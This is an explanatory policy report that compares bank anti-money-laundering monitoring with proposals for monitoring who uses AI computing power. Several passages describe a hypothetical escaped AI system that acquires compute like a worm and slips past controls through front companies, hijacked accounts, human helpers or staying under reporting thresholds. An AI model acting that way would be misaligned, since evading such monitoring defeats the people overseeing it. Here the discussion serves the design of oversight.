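# Anti-money-laundering transaction monitoring as an analogue for monitoring the use of AI computing power

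## How does bank transaction monitoring work, and why compare it with monitoring compute?

Money laundering is making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Most countries require banks to help detect it. Banks establish who their customers are, use software to search their payments for patterns linked to crime (transaction monitoring), and report suspicious cases to a government body. Some researchers want a similar duty for companies that rent out the computing power behind artificial intelligence. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make such companies check and monitor their largest customers, with banks as the model. The two are worth comparing because banks have decades of experience with this duty and computing companies have very little.

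The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects the banks' reports, divides laundering into three steps in its *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. In placement, the criminal gets the money into the financial system, perhaps by paying drug cash into a shop's account. In layering, the money moves between accounts until its origin is hard to trace. In integration, further transactions bring it back to the criminal looking legitimate, for instance as the price of a house. Honest people make the same kinds of deposits, transfers and purchases every day, so a single payment seldom reveals the crime, and banks look for patterns.

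### One payment through the American system

Suppose a small company, Harbour Tile, opens an account at an American bank. The bank must first establish who its customer is, a duty called know-your-customer, or KYC. It checks the company's registration and identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. It also asks what the account is for, and Harbour Tile's owner answers that the company sells tiles to local builders and expects to take in about $30,000 a month. If the company later opens a second account, the bank doesn't have to repeat the ownership check. FinCEN allowed this as an exception, and in November 2026 it proposed to add it to the permanent rule, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026).

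Eight months later, a wire transfer of $48,000 arrives from a foreign company that Harbour Tile has never dealt with. The next morning the money leaves in three transfers to accounts at other banks. One rule in the bank's monitoring software flags any account that passes on more than 90 per cent of a large incoming payment within two days. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, describes such systems as filters that can contain a few rules or a great many. Some banks have begun to add machine learning, which compares new payments with patterns in past data. Harbour Tile's payment matches the rule, so the software produces an alert for a person to review.

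The software has found a pattern that could indicate laundering but also fits some honest businesses, such as an importer who pays three suppliers as soon as a customer's money comes in. So an analyst at the bank opens Harbour Tile's file, compares the payment with what the owner said to expect, and looks for an invoice that would explain it. The analyst would close the alert if there were a good explanation. Here the analyst finds none and passes the case to the colleagues who decide whether to report it to the state.

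The legal test for that decision is in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a section of the online Code of Federal Regulations. A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on a transaction of at least $5,000, completed or merely attempted, if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise that it does;
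- the customer has designed the transaction to evade the reporting laws themselves;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank, having examined the facts, knows of no reasonable explanation.

Harbour Tile's payment falls under the last of these. Because the rule applies when a bank "has reason to suspect", a bank can break it by failing to notice what it should have noticed, as well as by noticing something and not reporting it.

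The bank has 30 calendar days to file from the day it first detects the facts, or up to 60 if it cannot yet name a suspect. If the laundering appears to be ongoing, the bank must also phone law enforcement immediately. It must keep its supporting documents for five years. It may not let the customer know that the report exists, and the law shields it from liability for reporting. The section does not require the bank to stop the payment, and in this example the $48,000 left weeks before the bank filed its report. After filing, the bank keeps watching the account and files again if the activity continues. GAO lists this as the last of five stages, after detection, alert handling, the decision and filing.

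The report goes into the database of FinCEN, the American financial intelligence unit (the general name for a state body that receives and analyses such reports). FinCEN's analysts study the reports for trends, and investigators elsewhere can search the database directly. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* states that 464 federal, state and local agencies have search access. A few federal agencies also download the data in bulk and combine it with their own files. A report may sit in the database until somebody searches for a name in it. Suppose that a year later a federal agent on a drug case searches for the name of Harbour Tile's owner. The agent finds the SAR, which leads to the three receiving accounts, and the bank must hand over its supporting papers on request.

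### Reports by threshold and reports by judgement

If Harbour Tile's owner had instead brought $12,000 in cash to the counter, the bank would have had to file a different form, the currency transaction report (CTR), whether or not it suspected anything. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a bank must file a CTR when cash transactions by or on behalf of one person add up to more than $10,000 in a single day. The bank must also verify the identity of the person at the counter and record on whose behalf that person is acting. The $48,000 wire needed no CTR because it was not cash.

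A SAR has a money threshold too, $5,000, but the bank files one only if someone there finds the transaction suspicious, and two careful analysts can disagree about that. They would not disagree about whether a deposit exceeds $10,000, so a fixed threshold is easy to apply and audit. It is also public, and a customer can stay under it by depositing $9,000 on Monday and another $9,000 on Tuesday. Splitting transactions to avoid a report is called structuring. It is a crime in itself, and banks must report it in a SAR, so SARs cover some of the transactions that the $10,000 threshold misses.

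eCFR's *Reports Required To Be Made By Banks* lets banks skip the CTR for government departments, companies listed on the main stock exchanges and established businesses that often handle large sums of cash. The duty to file SARs is separate and still applies to these customers, and the regulation gives the example of an exempt customer whose cash dealings rise sharply from one year to the next.

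Inflation also lowers the real value of a fixed threshold. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972, and FinCEN officials could not give GAO any record of the reasoning behind it. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. A House bill would raise it to $30,000 (Rep. Loudermilk's office, *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*). The Treasury is also considering higher thresholds for both kinds of report (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

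### How the system grew

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 amid concern about criminals depositing large amounts of cash. The act reduced bank secrecy by requiring banks to keep records, identify the people making transactions and report large cash dealings. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, according to FinCEN's timeline. For years the act had little effect because regulators did not enforce the reporting duty. Egan and Heim date the change to 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers.

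The Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 made laundering a federal crime, sixteen years after Congress had created a system for detecting it. The act also banned structuring and required banks to set up internal procedures for complying with the reporting rules. The Treasury founded FinCEN in 1990. In 1992, the Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act introduced the suspicious activity report, which replaced an older form for referring suspected crimes to the authorities. The 1992 act made banks' judgement of their own customers a permanent part of the system, alongside cash reporting.

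After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress widened the system again through the USA PATRIOT Act. The act made financing terrorism a crime, tightened the rules for identifying customers and required all financial institutions to run an anti-laundering programme. It also allowed institutions to share information about suspected laundering with one another. A further overhaul, the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, ordered reviews of the old rules and thresholds. Regulation has recently moved towards a lighter and more selective regime. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed to let institutions concentrate their programmes on higher-risk activity.

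Other countries run similar systems, largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 group of rich countries founded in 1989. The FATF publishes 40 recommendations, including customer identification, and its members write these into their own laws. It also lists countries with poor safeguards and calls on members to apply extra checks to customers from them. Many countries call the SAR a suspicious transaction report, or STR. National financial intelligence units exchange information through the Egmont Group, a network that had 182 members in fiscal 2025 by FinCEN's count.

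### Why compute providers are in a similar position

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Egan and Heim reported in 2023 that the amount used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010. Building data centres of that size is impractical for most developers, so they rent compute from providers, usually large cloud companies. "Compute monitoring" covers any scheme in which those providers, or the state, watch who uses large amounts of compute and for what.

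A compute provider can already estimate how many calculations a customer has run, because it bills by the hour for each chip. It also knows what kind of chips the customer ordered and how they are wired together. It is much harder to tell what the customer is doing with them, because training a new model and running a finished one both take a great deal of compute, and some providers sell "confidential" services that make it technically impossible for their own staff to look at a customer's data.

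Egan and Heim worry mainly about foreign militaries that rent chips they are not allowed to buy, and about developers who build dangerous models without any government noticing. In a footnote, they also imagine an AI system that behaves like a computer worm and acquires compute to copy itself. A system that had escaped its operators would need suitable hardware for every copy, which it could get by breaking into other people's machines or by renting. If it rented, the provider would see its account, source of payment and pattern of use, and could cut off its access at any time. The footnote proposes ensuring that whoever gains access to compute is a legitimate legal entity. That would stop a system with no legal identity, but not one working through a front company, a hijacked account or a human helper. To catch those cases, the provider would have to monitor what the account does after it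 opens, so banks' experience with alerts is relevant.

Monitoring bank transactions and monitoring computing power are alike in three ways. A private firm sees the activity while serving and billing its customers, the state does not see it unless the firm reports it, and the bad cases are rare and look much like lawful use from outside. These similarities do not imply that unusual patterns of chip use reveal as much as unusual patterns of payments, or that the harm unfolds at the same speed in both cases.

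### Four ways to measure a monitoring system

Confusion over the word "false" often leads to mistakes in arguments about monitoring. In an invented example, a bank has 100,000 customers, 100 of whom launder money, and its software flags 2,000 people in a year.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launderers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent customers | 1,920 | 97,980 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

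The **base rate** is the share of all monitored customers who are real cases (100 of 100,000, or 0.1 per cent). The **miss rate** is the share of real cases that the software never flags (20 of 100, or 20 per cent). The **false positive rate**, in the statistical sense, is the share of innocent customers that it flags (1,920 of 99,900, or about 1.9 per cent). **Precision** is the share of alerts that are correct (80 of 2,000, or 4 per cent).

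Banks often use "false positive rate" differently, to mean the share of alerts that are wrong, which is 100 per cent minus precision. In the table that is 1,920 out of 2,000, or 96 per cent. Both figures describe the same software on the same day. A banker who complains of a 96 per cent false positive rate means that most alerts are wrong, not that the system flags nearly everybody.

A real bank cannot fill in most of this table. It knows that it flagged 2,000 customers and left 98,000 alone, but it cannot count the 20 launderers among the 98,000, so it does not know its miss rate. Precision is easier to estimate, but the estimate depends on which alerts count as right. If an alert is right whenever the bank goes on to file a SAR, precision measures how often the analysts agreed with the software, and some of those SARs will concern innocent people. For a better estimate, the bank would have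 to learn what happened to its reports. In all seven of GAO's group interviews, financial institutions asked for more feedback of that kind.

The four quantities are tied together. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false positive rate in the statistical sense,

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

The top line is the share of all customers who are flagged launderers, and the bottom line is the share who are flagged, launderers or not. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of the 100,000 customers were launderers instead of 100, the same software would catch 8 of them and still flag about 1,920 innocent people, so precision would fall from 4 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, or one good alert in roughly 240. To get back to 4 per cent, the bank would need software that flags innocent customers a tenth as often and still catches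 the same share of launderers.

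## Which compute-monitoring schemes borrow from banking, and what would they watch?

The United States does not yet require compute providers to monitor their customers as banks must. Researchers have proposed such a duty, the Commerce Department drafted part of one in January 2024, and since November 2026 a licensing rule has required some data centres to find out who is behind their customers. Some of these schemes check who the customer is, while others track how much compute the customer uses or what kind of job the chips are running.

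### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a scheme that begins with a threshold, as cash reporting does, but the threshold is set in operations (single multiplications or additions) instead of dollars. The provider estimates a customer's total by multiplying the chip-hours it billed (one chip-hour is one chip for one hour) by the chip's top speed and by the share of that speed the chip is likely to reach in practice.

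Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Each can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at a precision common in training, and a real job might reach a third of that. At that rate, the customer would use about 5.7 × 10²³ operations a day and cross a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in a US executive order of October 2023, on day 176. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, here days 88 and 141, to give the provider time to complete its checks. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

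They suggested setting the first threshold at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. The government would revise the threshold regularly, since developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

A customer approaching the threshold would face checks much like those Harbour Tile faced at its bank. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and board members. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it would record date of birth, nationality, home address and an official identity number. It would check all this against government registries. It would also ask in general terms what the compute is for and, if the customer plans to sublet the chips, who will use them.

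After that, the provider would keep watching from a distance. It would look for purchases that grow too large for the stated project and for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training from a customer who said it would only run finished models. This is the part of the scheme closest to transaction monitoring, because the provider compares what the customer does with what the customer said, as the bank's analyst did with Harbour Tile's $48,000.

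Reports to the government would depend on "high-risk" profiles that the government defines. Some suggested criteria are lists to check, such as the US sanctions list and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. Others call for judgement, such as a director's ties to a country of concern, an unclear source of funding, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need. A bank's duty is wider, because it must also report conduct that fits no profile if it can find no reasonable explanation for it. Under the compute scheme, a new kind of misuse would be reported only if a profile already covered it.

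The scheme would also be poor at detecting an AI system that has escaped its operators. Egan and Heim consider the compute used to develop models and leave out the compute used to run them. A hundred H100s working all year at a third of their top speed perform about 10²⁴ operations, one per cent of a 10²⁶ threshold. An escaped system that ran its copies on that many chips would never trigger the identity checks.

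### The lessons they took from banking

Egan and Heim want regulators to penalize deliberate violations heavily from the start, because banks took their duties seriously only after a large fine. They also suggest paying employees who report violations, as American anti-money-laundering law does. They add that the compute sector is at a disadvantage because it has no established bodies for policing access and regulators know much less about the technology than the companies do.

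Under the scheme, providers would identify their customers' beneficial owners, because criminals have often hidden behind shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped for help from a US rule that would require companies to report their owners to FinCEN from January 2024. FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025, so a provider would have to do more of the research itself. Egan and Heim also propose that government investigators make spot checks on customers, which is practical only while there are few customers.

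Egan and Heim expect developers to try splitting training runs to stay under the reporting threshold, as bank customers do with deposits. They say providers should therefore look for single customers behind several accounts and share information with competitors. American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges, so they ask the government for guidance. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. They propose a body like the FATF to coordinate between countries.

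Egan and Heim do not expect their scheme to cost as much as bank compliance. In 2023 only a handful of models had used as much compute as their suggested threshold. A customer that large orders thousands of chips and spends tens of millions of dollars, which usually means negotiating with a sales team that already wants to know who will pay. Egan and Heim predict that nearly all customers will be either far below the threshold or well above it, so providers would spend little effort on borderline cases. Providers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon can also afford the staff.

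That forecast holds as long as the scheme covers only the largest training runs. Egan and Heim expected more customers to cross the threshold over time, because training compute was doubling every six to twelve months. They also accepted that some smaller models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but left those to other safeguards because a threshold low enough to catch every model would produce too much information to be useful. A scheme meant to find small dangerous models or escaped systems would have to monitor many more customers, and its cost would compare much less favourably with that of banking.

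### Four roles for a provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave providers a larger part. They describe four roles:

- **Security:** protecting customers' models and data from theft.
- **Record keeping:** storing information about who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards.
- **Verification:** checking that customers are who they say they are and that their use matches what they have declared.
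- **Enforcement:** limiting or cutting off a customer who breaks the rules.

Under this scheme, the provider would in many cases hand over its records only when it had found a violation or received a lawful demand. For some activities, such as a very large training run, the state might require a report every time. A bank has less choice, because it must report every case that meets the legal test for suspicion.

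Heim and colleagues judge record keeping "highly feasible" because providers already collect most of the data for billing and maintenance. They say a provider can easily close an account, and routinely does, but cannot stop just one model among a customer's jobs, because it would have to look at the customer's code or data. To disable a worm-like AI system, for example, a provider would currently have to shut down the whole account, and could do so only after something had drawn its attention to that account.

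### How workload classification would work

Workload classification is an attempt to tell training from other jobs without opening the customer's files, since counting operations does not show what they were for.

Some layers of evidence are easier to fake than others. A customer can invent a name or disguise an internet address, but it can hardly alter the provider's own record of which chips it rented and for how long. Power draw and the traffic between machines fall in between, because a customer can change its software to disguise them, but the job will probably run more slowly. The code and data would show for certain what the customer is running, but providers do not normally inspect them.

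A big training run should be recognisable by a combination of these signals. Heim and colleagues expected one in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips, keep them busy at a fairly constant rate, pass data between them in regular patterns and exchange little with the outside internet. A model serving the public, by contrast, exchanges data with its users all day. In interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, six commercial providers told the researchers that companies like theirs often already collect such signals to tune their services.

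The researchers then set out how a provider might build a classifier:

1. It lists the combinations of hardware it sells that could train a frontier model efficiently. The list may be short, since providers tend to specialise.
2. It gathers labelled examples of known jobs on that hardware, perhaps together with other providers.
3. It sets thresholds that separate the kinds of job, or trains a machine-learning model to do so, and tests them on the examples.
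4. When a customer uses hardware on the list, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks for a declaration of what the job is. It runs the classifier to check the declaration, and a person follows up if the result is uncertain.

Like a bank's procedure, the last step has a stated purpose, an automated comparison and a human review. The important difference is that the compute provider's software has to infer what the customer is doing, whereas a bank's software already has the amount, time, sender and recipient of each payment.

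Such classifiers have done well in tests under easy conditions. One group sorted AI jobs among ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Others reached similar accuracy on scientific computing jobs, some of them using power draw alone. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than a commercial provider would see. They add that the tests used only a few kinds and sizes of hardware, and that an error rate of 5 per cent may be far too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

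Suppose a provider classifies 1,000 large jobs, five of which are undeclared training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of those runs and 5 per cent of the other jobs. It would probably flag all five runs, along with about 50 of the other 995 jobs, giving roughly ten false alerts for every correct one. With only 55 alerts, the provider could still investigate each one carefully. The same error rate across a million ordinary jobs would produce about 50,000 false alerts.

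### What engineers have demonstrated

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring compute, verifying claims about it and enforcing rules. It rates the readiness of each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative, based on published research rather than new tests.

The deployable group is mostly measures that companies and governments already use. Providers keep billing records and can suspend accounts, governments restrict chip exports, and inspectors can visit a data centre. Ansari also includes workload classification, provided the customer cooperates. That rating relies on the 95 per cent result, which Ansari describes as accuracy in identifying AI training. But the experiment tested only whether a classifier could tell one AI job from another, not whether it could find a training run among everything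 else in a data centre. No one has systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguise their jobs.

Power monitoring has a similar weakness. A large training run draws a lot of electricity for a long time, but so does a climate model or a molecular simulation. Ansari found no published study that gives a false positive rate for detecting training from power use. Without that rate, nobody can calculate what share of power-based alerts would be correct.

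Customer identification is rated only "near-term", although it needs no new technology. A single provider could start identifying customers immediately, but a customer it turned away could split the work among several other providers, and providers have no system for detecting this.

The mechanisms that would give a regulator stronger evidence are further off. One is a tamper-resistant meter on the chip that counts operations. The H100 already has counters that could be a starting point, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and the owner can reach them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to get into sufficient use. Another is confidential computing, which some providers already sell and which can also issue a signed statement about what ran. A customer could use that statement to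 prove that it had not exceeded a limit, without revealing its model. According to Ansari in April 2026, the versions on AI chips could not yet cover a job spread over many chips, as frontier training always is.

### A proposal that does without the providers

A short forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, takes its name from anti-money laundering (AML) but has little in common with the schemes above. Its author imagines a future treaty that limits the size of training runs and asks how anyone would find a hidden data centre. The answer is to collect public traces of large computing projects and join them into one picture. The suggested traces include:

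- company registers and ownership chains, to find shell companies that buy or lease equipment;
- public tenders and customs records for chips, cooling equipment and generators, including orders split between companies;
- building permits and satellite images of new or growing sites;
- unusual electricity or water use, and job advertisements for data-centre staff.

The proposal borrows the work of banking's financial intelligence unit, but not customer checks or reports from providers. The unit looks for connections between pieces of information that mean little separately, so the proposal could reveal a data centre whose owner rents to nobody, which a scheme based on cloud customers would miss. It would do little to find an escaped system that rented a few machines in a well-known data centre, because nothing visible from outside would change.

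The author calls the idea "still very raw" and says that the list of possible data sources came from an AI chatbot and is meant only as examples. But the post mentions a commercial database of AI data centres and a tool that the author's acquaintances built to estimate Ukraine's computing capacity from public purchasing records. Both suggest that parts of the idea are feasible. The author does not test whether the combined traces would tell a secret training site from an ordinary new data centre.

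### The American proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department's draft rule combined orders from two presidents. President Trump's order of January 2021 told the department to make cloud companies identify their customers, so that foreign hackers could not rent American servers anonymously. President Biden's order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who train very large models, with the threshold set at 10²⁶ operations.

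As Heim and colleagues describe the draft, it would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, and to tell the department when a foreign customer carried out a large training run. The government could have made them restrict an account, or all accounts from a given country, after a demonstrated pattern of malicious hacking. The draft would not have let it stop a foreign customer from training a model that might do harm later.

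In banking terms, the draft combined know-your-customer checks with something like a currency transaction report, because the size of a training run alone would have triggered a report. The draft did not cover American customers. Biden's order instead required American developers to report their own large training runs, and required owners of the biggest computing clusters to report their locations. The threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at top speed.

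The main objections were to the duty to identify all foreign customers, however small. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had raised them in 2023, before the draft appeared. According to Heim and colleagues, critics argued that the duty would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American cloud services less competitive abroad. The researchers reply that a scheme confined to frontier AI would affect only a few large companies, removing much of the burden and most of the privacy problem. Egan and Heim had suggested a compromise of light checks for everyone and thorough checks for customers near the threshold.

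Narrowing the scheme addresses the complaint about burden but gives up the purpose of the 2021 order, because a hacker needs only a few ordinary servers and would fall far below any frontier threshold. On competition, Heim and colleagues concede that customers could move to countries with looser rules, and they see international adoption as the remedy.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training-run reports. The identification duty was based separately on the 2021 order, but the Commerce Department appears never to have issued a final rule. As of December 2026, American providers therefore have neither duty. Ansari nevertheless treats Biden's order as proof that reporting by cloud providers is workable, which goes too far because the part of the order covering providers never got past a draft.

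The European Union places extra obligations on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to check the compute figures developers report.

### The licensing rule of November 2026

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but they did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries. According to the law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. Egan and Heim named this gap as a main reason for their scheme.

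The Bureau of Industry and Security has now narrowed it with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender has "knowledge" that the centre will provide a significant volume of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The agency decides on applications case by case. The rule also applies when a data centre that already has its chips starts to serve such customers. A centre that was serving them before the rule has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

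"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the threshold equals around 330 B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by spreading customers over several sites.

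This threshold applies to capacity at a given moment, whereas Egan and Heim would count the total operations performed over months. It is also far lower, since 760 H100s running at a third of their top speed would need more than twelve years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the earlier proposals would, but only those with the specified foreign ties. It does not cover an American start-up with 50,000 chips or an escaped AI system that rents through a French front company.

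The rule does make data centres investigate their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership, so one element of bank-style customer checks is now law. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. A data centre that relies on this exemption needs to know what its customer's chips are doing, but it has only what the customer tells it and what it can infer from outside.

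### A licence compared with a duty to report suspicion

A bank must file a report if it "has reason to suspect" a crime. The export regulations set a higher standard, "knowledge", which they have long defined to include awareness that something is highly probable. Vague unease about a customer does not meet that standard, but the authorities can infer awareness if a company, such as a data centre operator, deliberately ignored the facts.

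The timing also differs. Harbour Tile's bank could send the $48,000 and report it weeks later. A data centre that knows a Chinese company will use 1,000 H100s must obtain permission before the chips change hands or change use, so the rule can prevent the activity as well as record it. In this respect the rule is more like financial sanctions, which require a bank to refuse or freeze a payment, than suspicious activity reporting.

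However, the government learns less, because it hears only from companies that recognise they need a licence and apply for one. If an operator in Norway has doubts about a customer but finds no Chinese parent company, it has nothing to file under the licence requirement, so an investigator who later looks into that customer has no database of earlier doubts to search. A data centre therefore has an incentive to protect itself by turning customers away, instead of by reporting more as a bank can.

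| Element in banking | Counterpart for compute | Status in the United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying customers and beneficial owners | Checks on customers near a compute threshold (Egan and Heim) or on all foreign customers (January 2024 draft) | Proposed; in force only as due diligence under the November 2026 rule |
| Asking what the account is for | Customer's declaration of what the compute is for | Proposed |
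| Transaction monitoring | Counting chip-hours and classifying workloads (Heim and colleagues) | Proposed as a duty; providers already hold much of the data |
| Currency transaction report | Report of any training run above a set number of operations | Proposed for cloud providers in 2024; its legal basis ended in 2025 |
| Suspicious activity report | Report of customers who match a high-risk profile | Proposed; a general duty to report suspicion is absent |
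| Legal protection for those who report, and secrecy towards the customer | None | Absent |
| Ban on structuring | Counting linked data centres together | In force for the licence threshold; an offence of splitting training runs is absent |
| Financial sanctions | Licence for serving companies from China and other embargoed countries | In force above 12,000,000 TPP |
| Sharing information between banks | Sharing information between providers | Proposed |
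| Financial intelligence unit | Commerce Department unit for AI (Egan and Heim), or analysis of public traces (*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*) | Proposed |
| FATF | International body for compute controls | Proposed |

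## How many of the alerts are false?

In 2017, large American banks filed about one suspicious activity report for every 25 alerts they reviewed, according to *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute. Banks seldom find out which of their customers were laundering money, so this ratio doesn't show how many of the alerts were false or whether the reports were right.

### The Bank Policy Institute's survey

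The nineteen participating banks, with assets from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion, supplied their own figures. The institute's general counsel, John Court, describes it in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026) as a research and advocacy group supported by large banks. Those banks would benefit from lighter rules, which gives them and the institute an interest in showing that much of the work is wasted. FinCEN could check the number of reports against its own database, but only the banks know how many alerts they reviewed.

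Together the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 SARs, equal to 4 per cent of the number of alerts. They also filed more than 5.2 million currency transaction reports. Among the banks that record inquiries from law enforcement, the median share of SARs that drew a follow-up inquiry was 4 per cent, and the average share of currency transaction reports that did so was 0.44 per cent. Even among the roughly 2.36 million customers whom the banks had labelled "high risk", the median bank filed SARs on only about 6 per cent, and investigators followed up on 0.3 per cent.

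If banks had received inquiries from investigators about 4 per cent of all 640,000 SARs, the total would be 25,600, or 0.16 per cent of the alerts (one in 625). This is only an illustration, because 4 per cent is the median across banks, and the rate across all SARs may differ. Suppose one bank files 90,000 SARs and receives inquiries about 1 per cent of them, while two smaller banks file 5,000 each and receive inquiries about 4 and 20 per cent. The median is 4 per cent, but only 2,100 of the 100,000 SARs, or 2.1 per cent, led to inquiries. The banks that record inquiries may also differ from those that don't.

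People who quote the study often drop this distinction. The Bank Policy Institute has since written that only about 4 per cent of the 640,000 SARs led to any follow-up, and the same mistake appears in the summary of *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, a primer from the American Action Forum, a think tank. Investigators can also use a report without making an inquiry. The agent who found Harbour Tile's SAR in the database could have read it without contacting the bank, and in a 2020 GAO survey, more than 72 per cent of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used bank reports in investigations.

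The 4 per cent ratio of SARs to alerts is also an imperfect measure of how many alerts led to a report. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) points out that the banks counted only money-laundering alerts but included fraud cases among their SARs. Some SARs therefore had no matching alert, which makes the ratio too high. But a bank can combine several alerts in one SAR, so more than 4 per cent of the alerts may have contributed to a report. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which effect is larger.

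### Different meanings of "false"

A bank can dismiss an alert when an analyst first reviews it, or later, once it has become a "case" and the bank is deciding whether to file a SAR. FinCEN's notice cites the institute's study, which found that an average of 42 per cent of cases led to a SAR at 13 of the banks. If that held for all 19 banks, their 640,000 SARs came from about 1.5 million cases, and analysts dismissed about 90 per cent of the 16 million alerts at first review. The share of false alerts would then be about 90 per cent counting only those dismissed at first review, or 96 per cent including cases that did not lead to a SAR.

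According to *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), a paper for the research institute of the payments network Swift, banks' investigators internationally judge about 70 to 95 per cent of alerts to be false, and 2 to 10 per cent lead to a report. Redhead counts an alert as false only if investigators find it neither unusual nor suspicious. Some alerts are therefore neither false nor reported, because they are unusual enough to investigate but not suspicious enough to report.

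Redhead, who previously worked on financial crime at the bank HSBC, drew on publications by four consultancies and on 63 interviews in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific in 2020. The interviewees most often put the share of false alerts at 80 to 90 per cent and indicated that it had hardly changed for decades. These are practitioners' estimates, which are weaker evidence than a count. British firms that answered PwC's *EMEA AML Survey 2024* (2024) still reported high volumes of false positives and backlogs of alerts.

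The share of alerts that lead to a report also varies widely between types of banking. Redhead quotes a survey by the consultancy EY in which the share was 14 per cent in retail banking, 5 per cent for corporate customers, 1 per cent in wealth management and 0.2 per cent in capital markets. A head of monitoring at one European institution told Redhead that frequent adjustment of the software had raised its share above 30 per cent. Interviewees estimated that 50 to 60 per cent of alerts from employees who had noticed something odd led to a report. Employees usually apply some common sense before raising an alert, which the software cannot do.

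### Where the 95 per cent figure comes from

The trade magazine Retail Banker International has observed that a 95 per cent estimate of the false share "keeps popping up". Writers credit it to different sources. Furst (2017), in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's website, attributes a range of 90 to 95 per cent to the consultancy PwC. A likely source is a 2010 PwC paper on adjusting monitoring systems, which Redhead lists among the sources for the false positive range. Harinder Singh Sudan, an executive at another software company, appears to credit the figure to *Global Investigations Review*, a legal journal. FF News, writing about a third vendor, quotes the consultancy McKinsey for "more than 90%".

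These citations lead to consultancies and a legal journal, and none of them identifies a count of alerts at particular banks. The 95 per cent figure is therefore an industry estimate, not a well-sourced measurement, and companies that sell replacement software have a reason to repeat it.

The 95 per cent figure may still be roughly right, since the Bank Policy Institute's counts imply that 96 per cent of alerts did not lead to a report. But people use the figure to mean different things. Sudan writes that 95 per cent of alerts are false and that only 40 per cent of the rest lead to a report, which means 20 reports per 1,000 alerts. If 95 per cent is instead the share of alerts that lead to no report, a bank files 50 per 1,000.

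### Why rare crimes produce mostly false alerts

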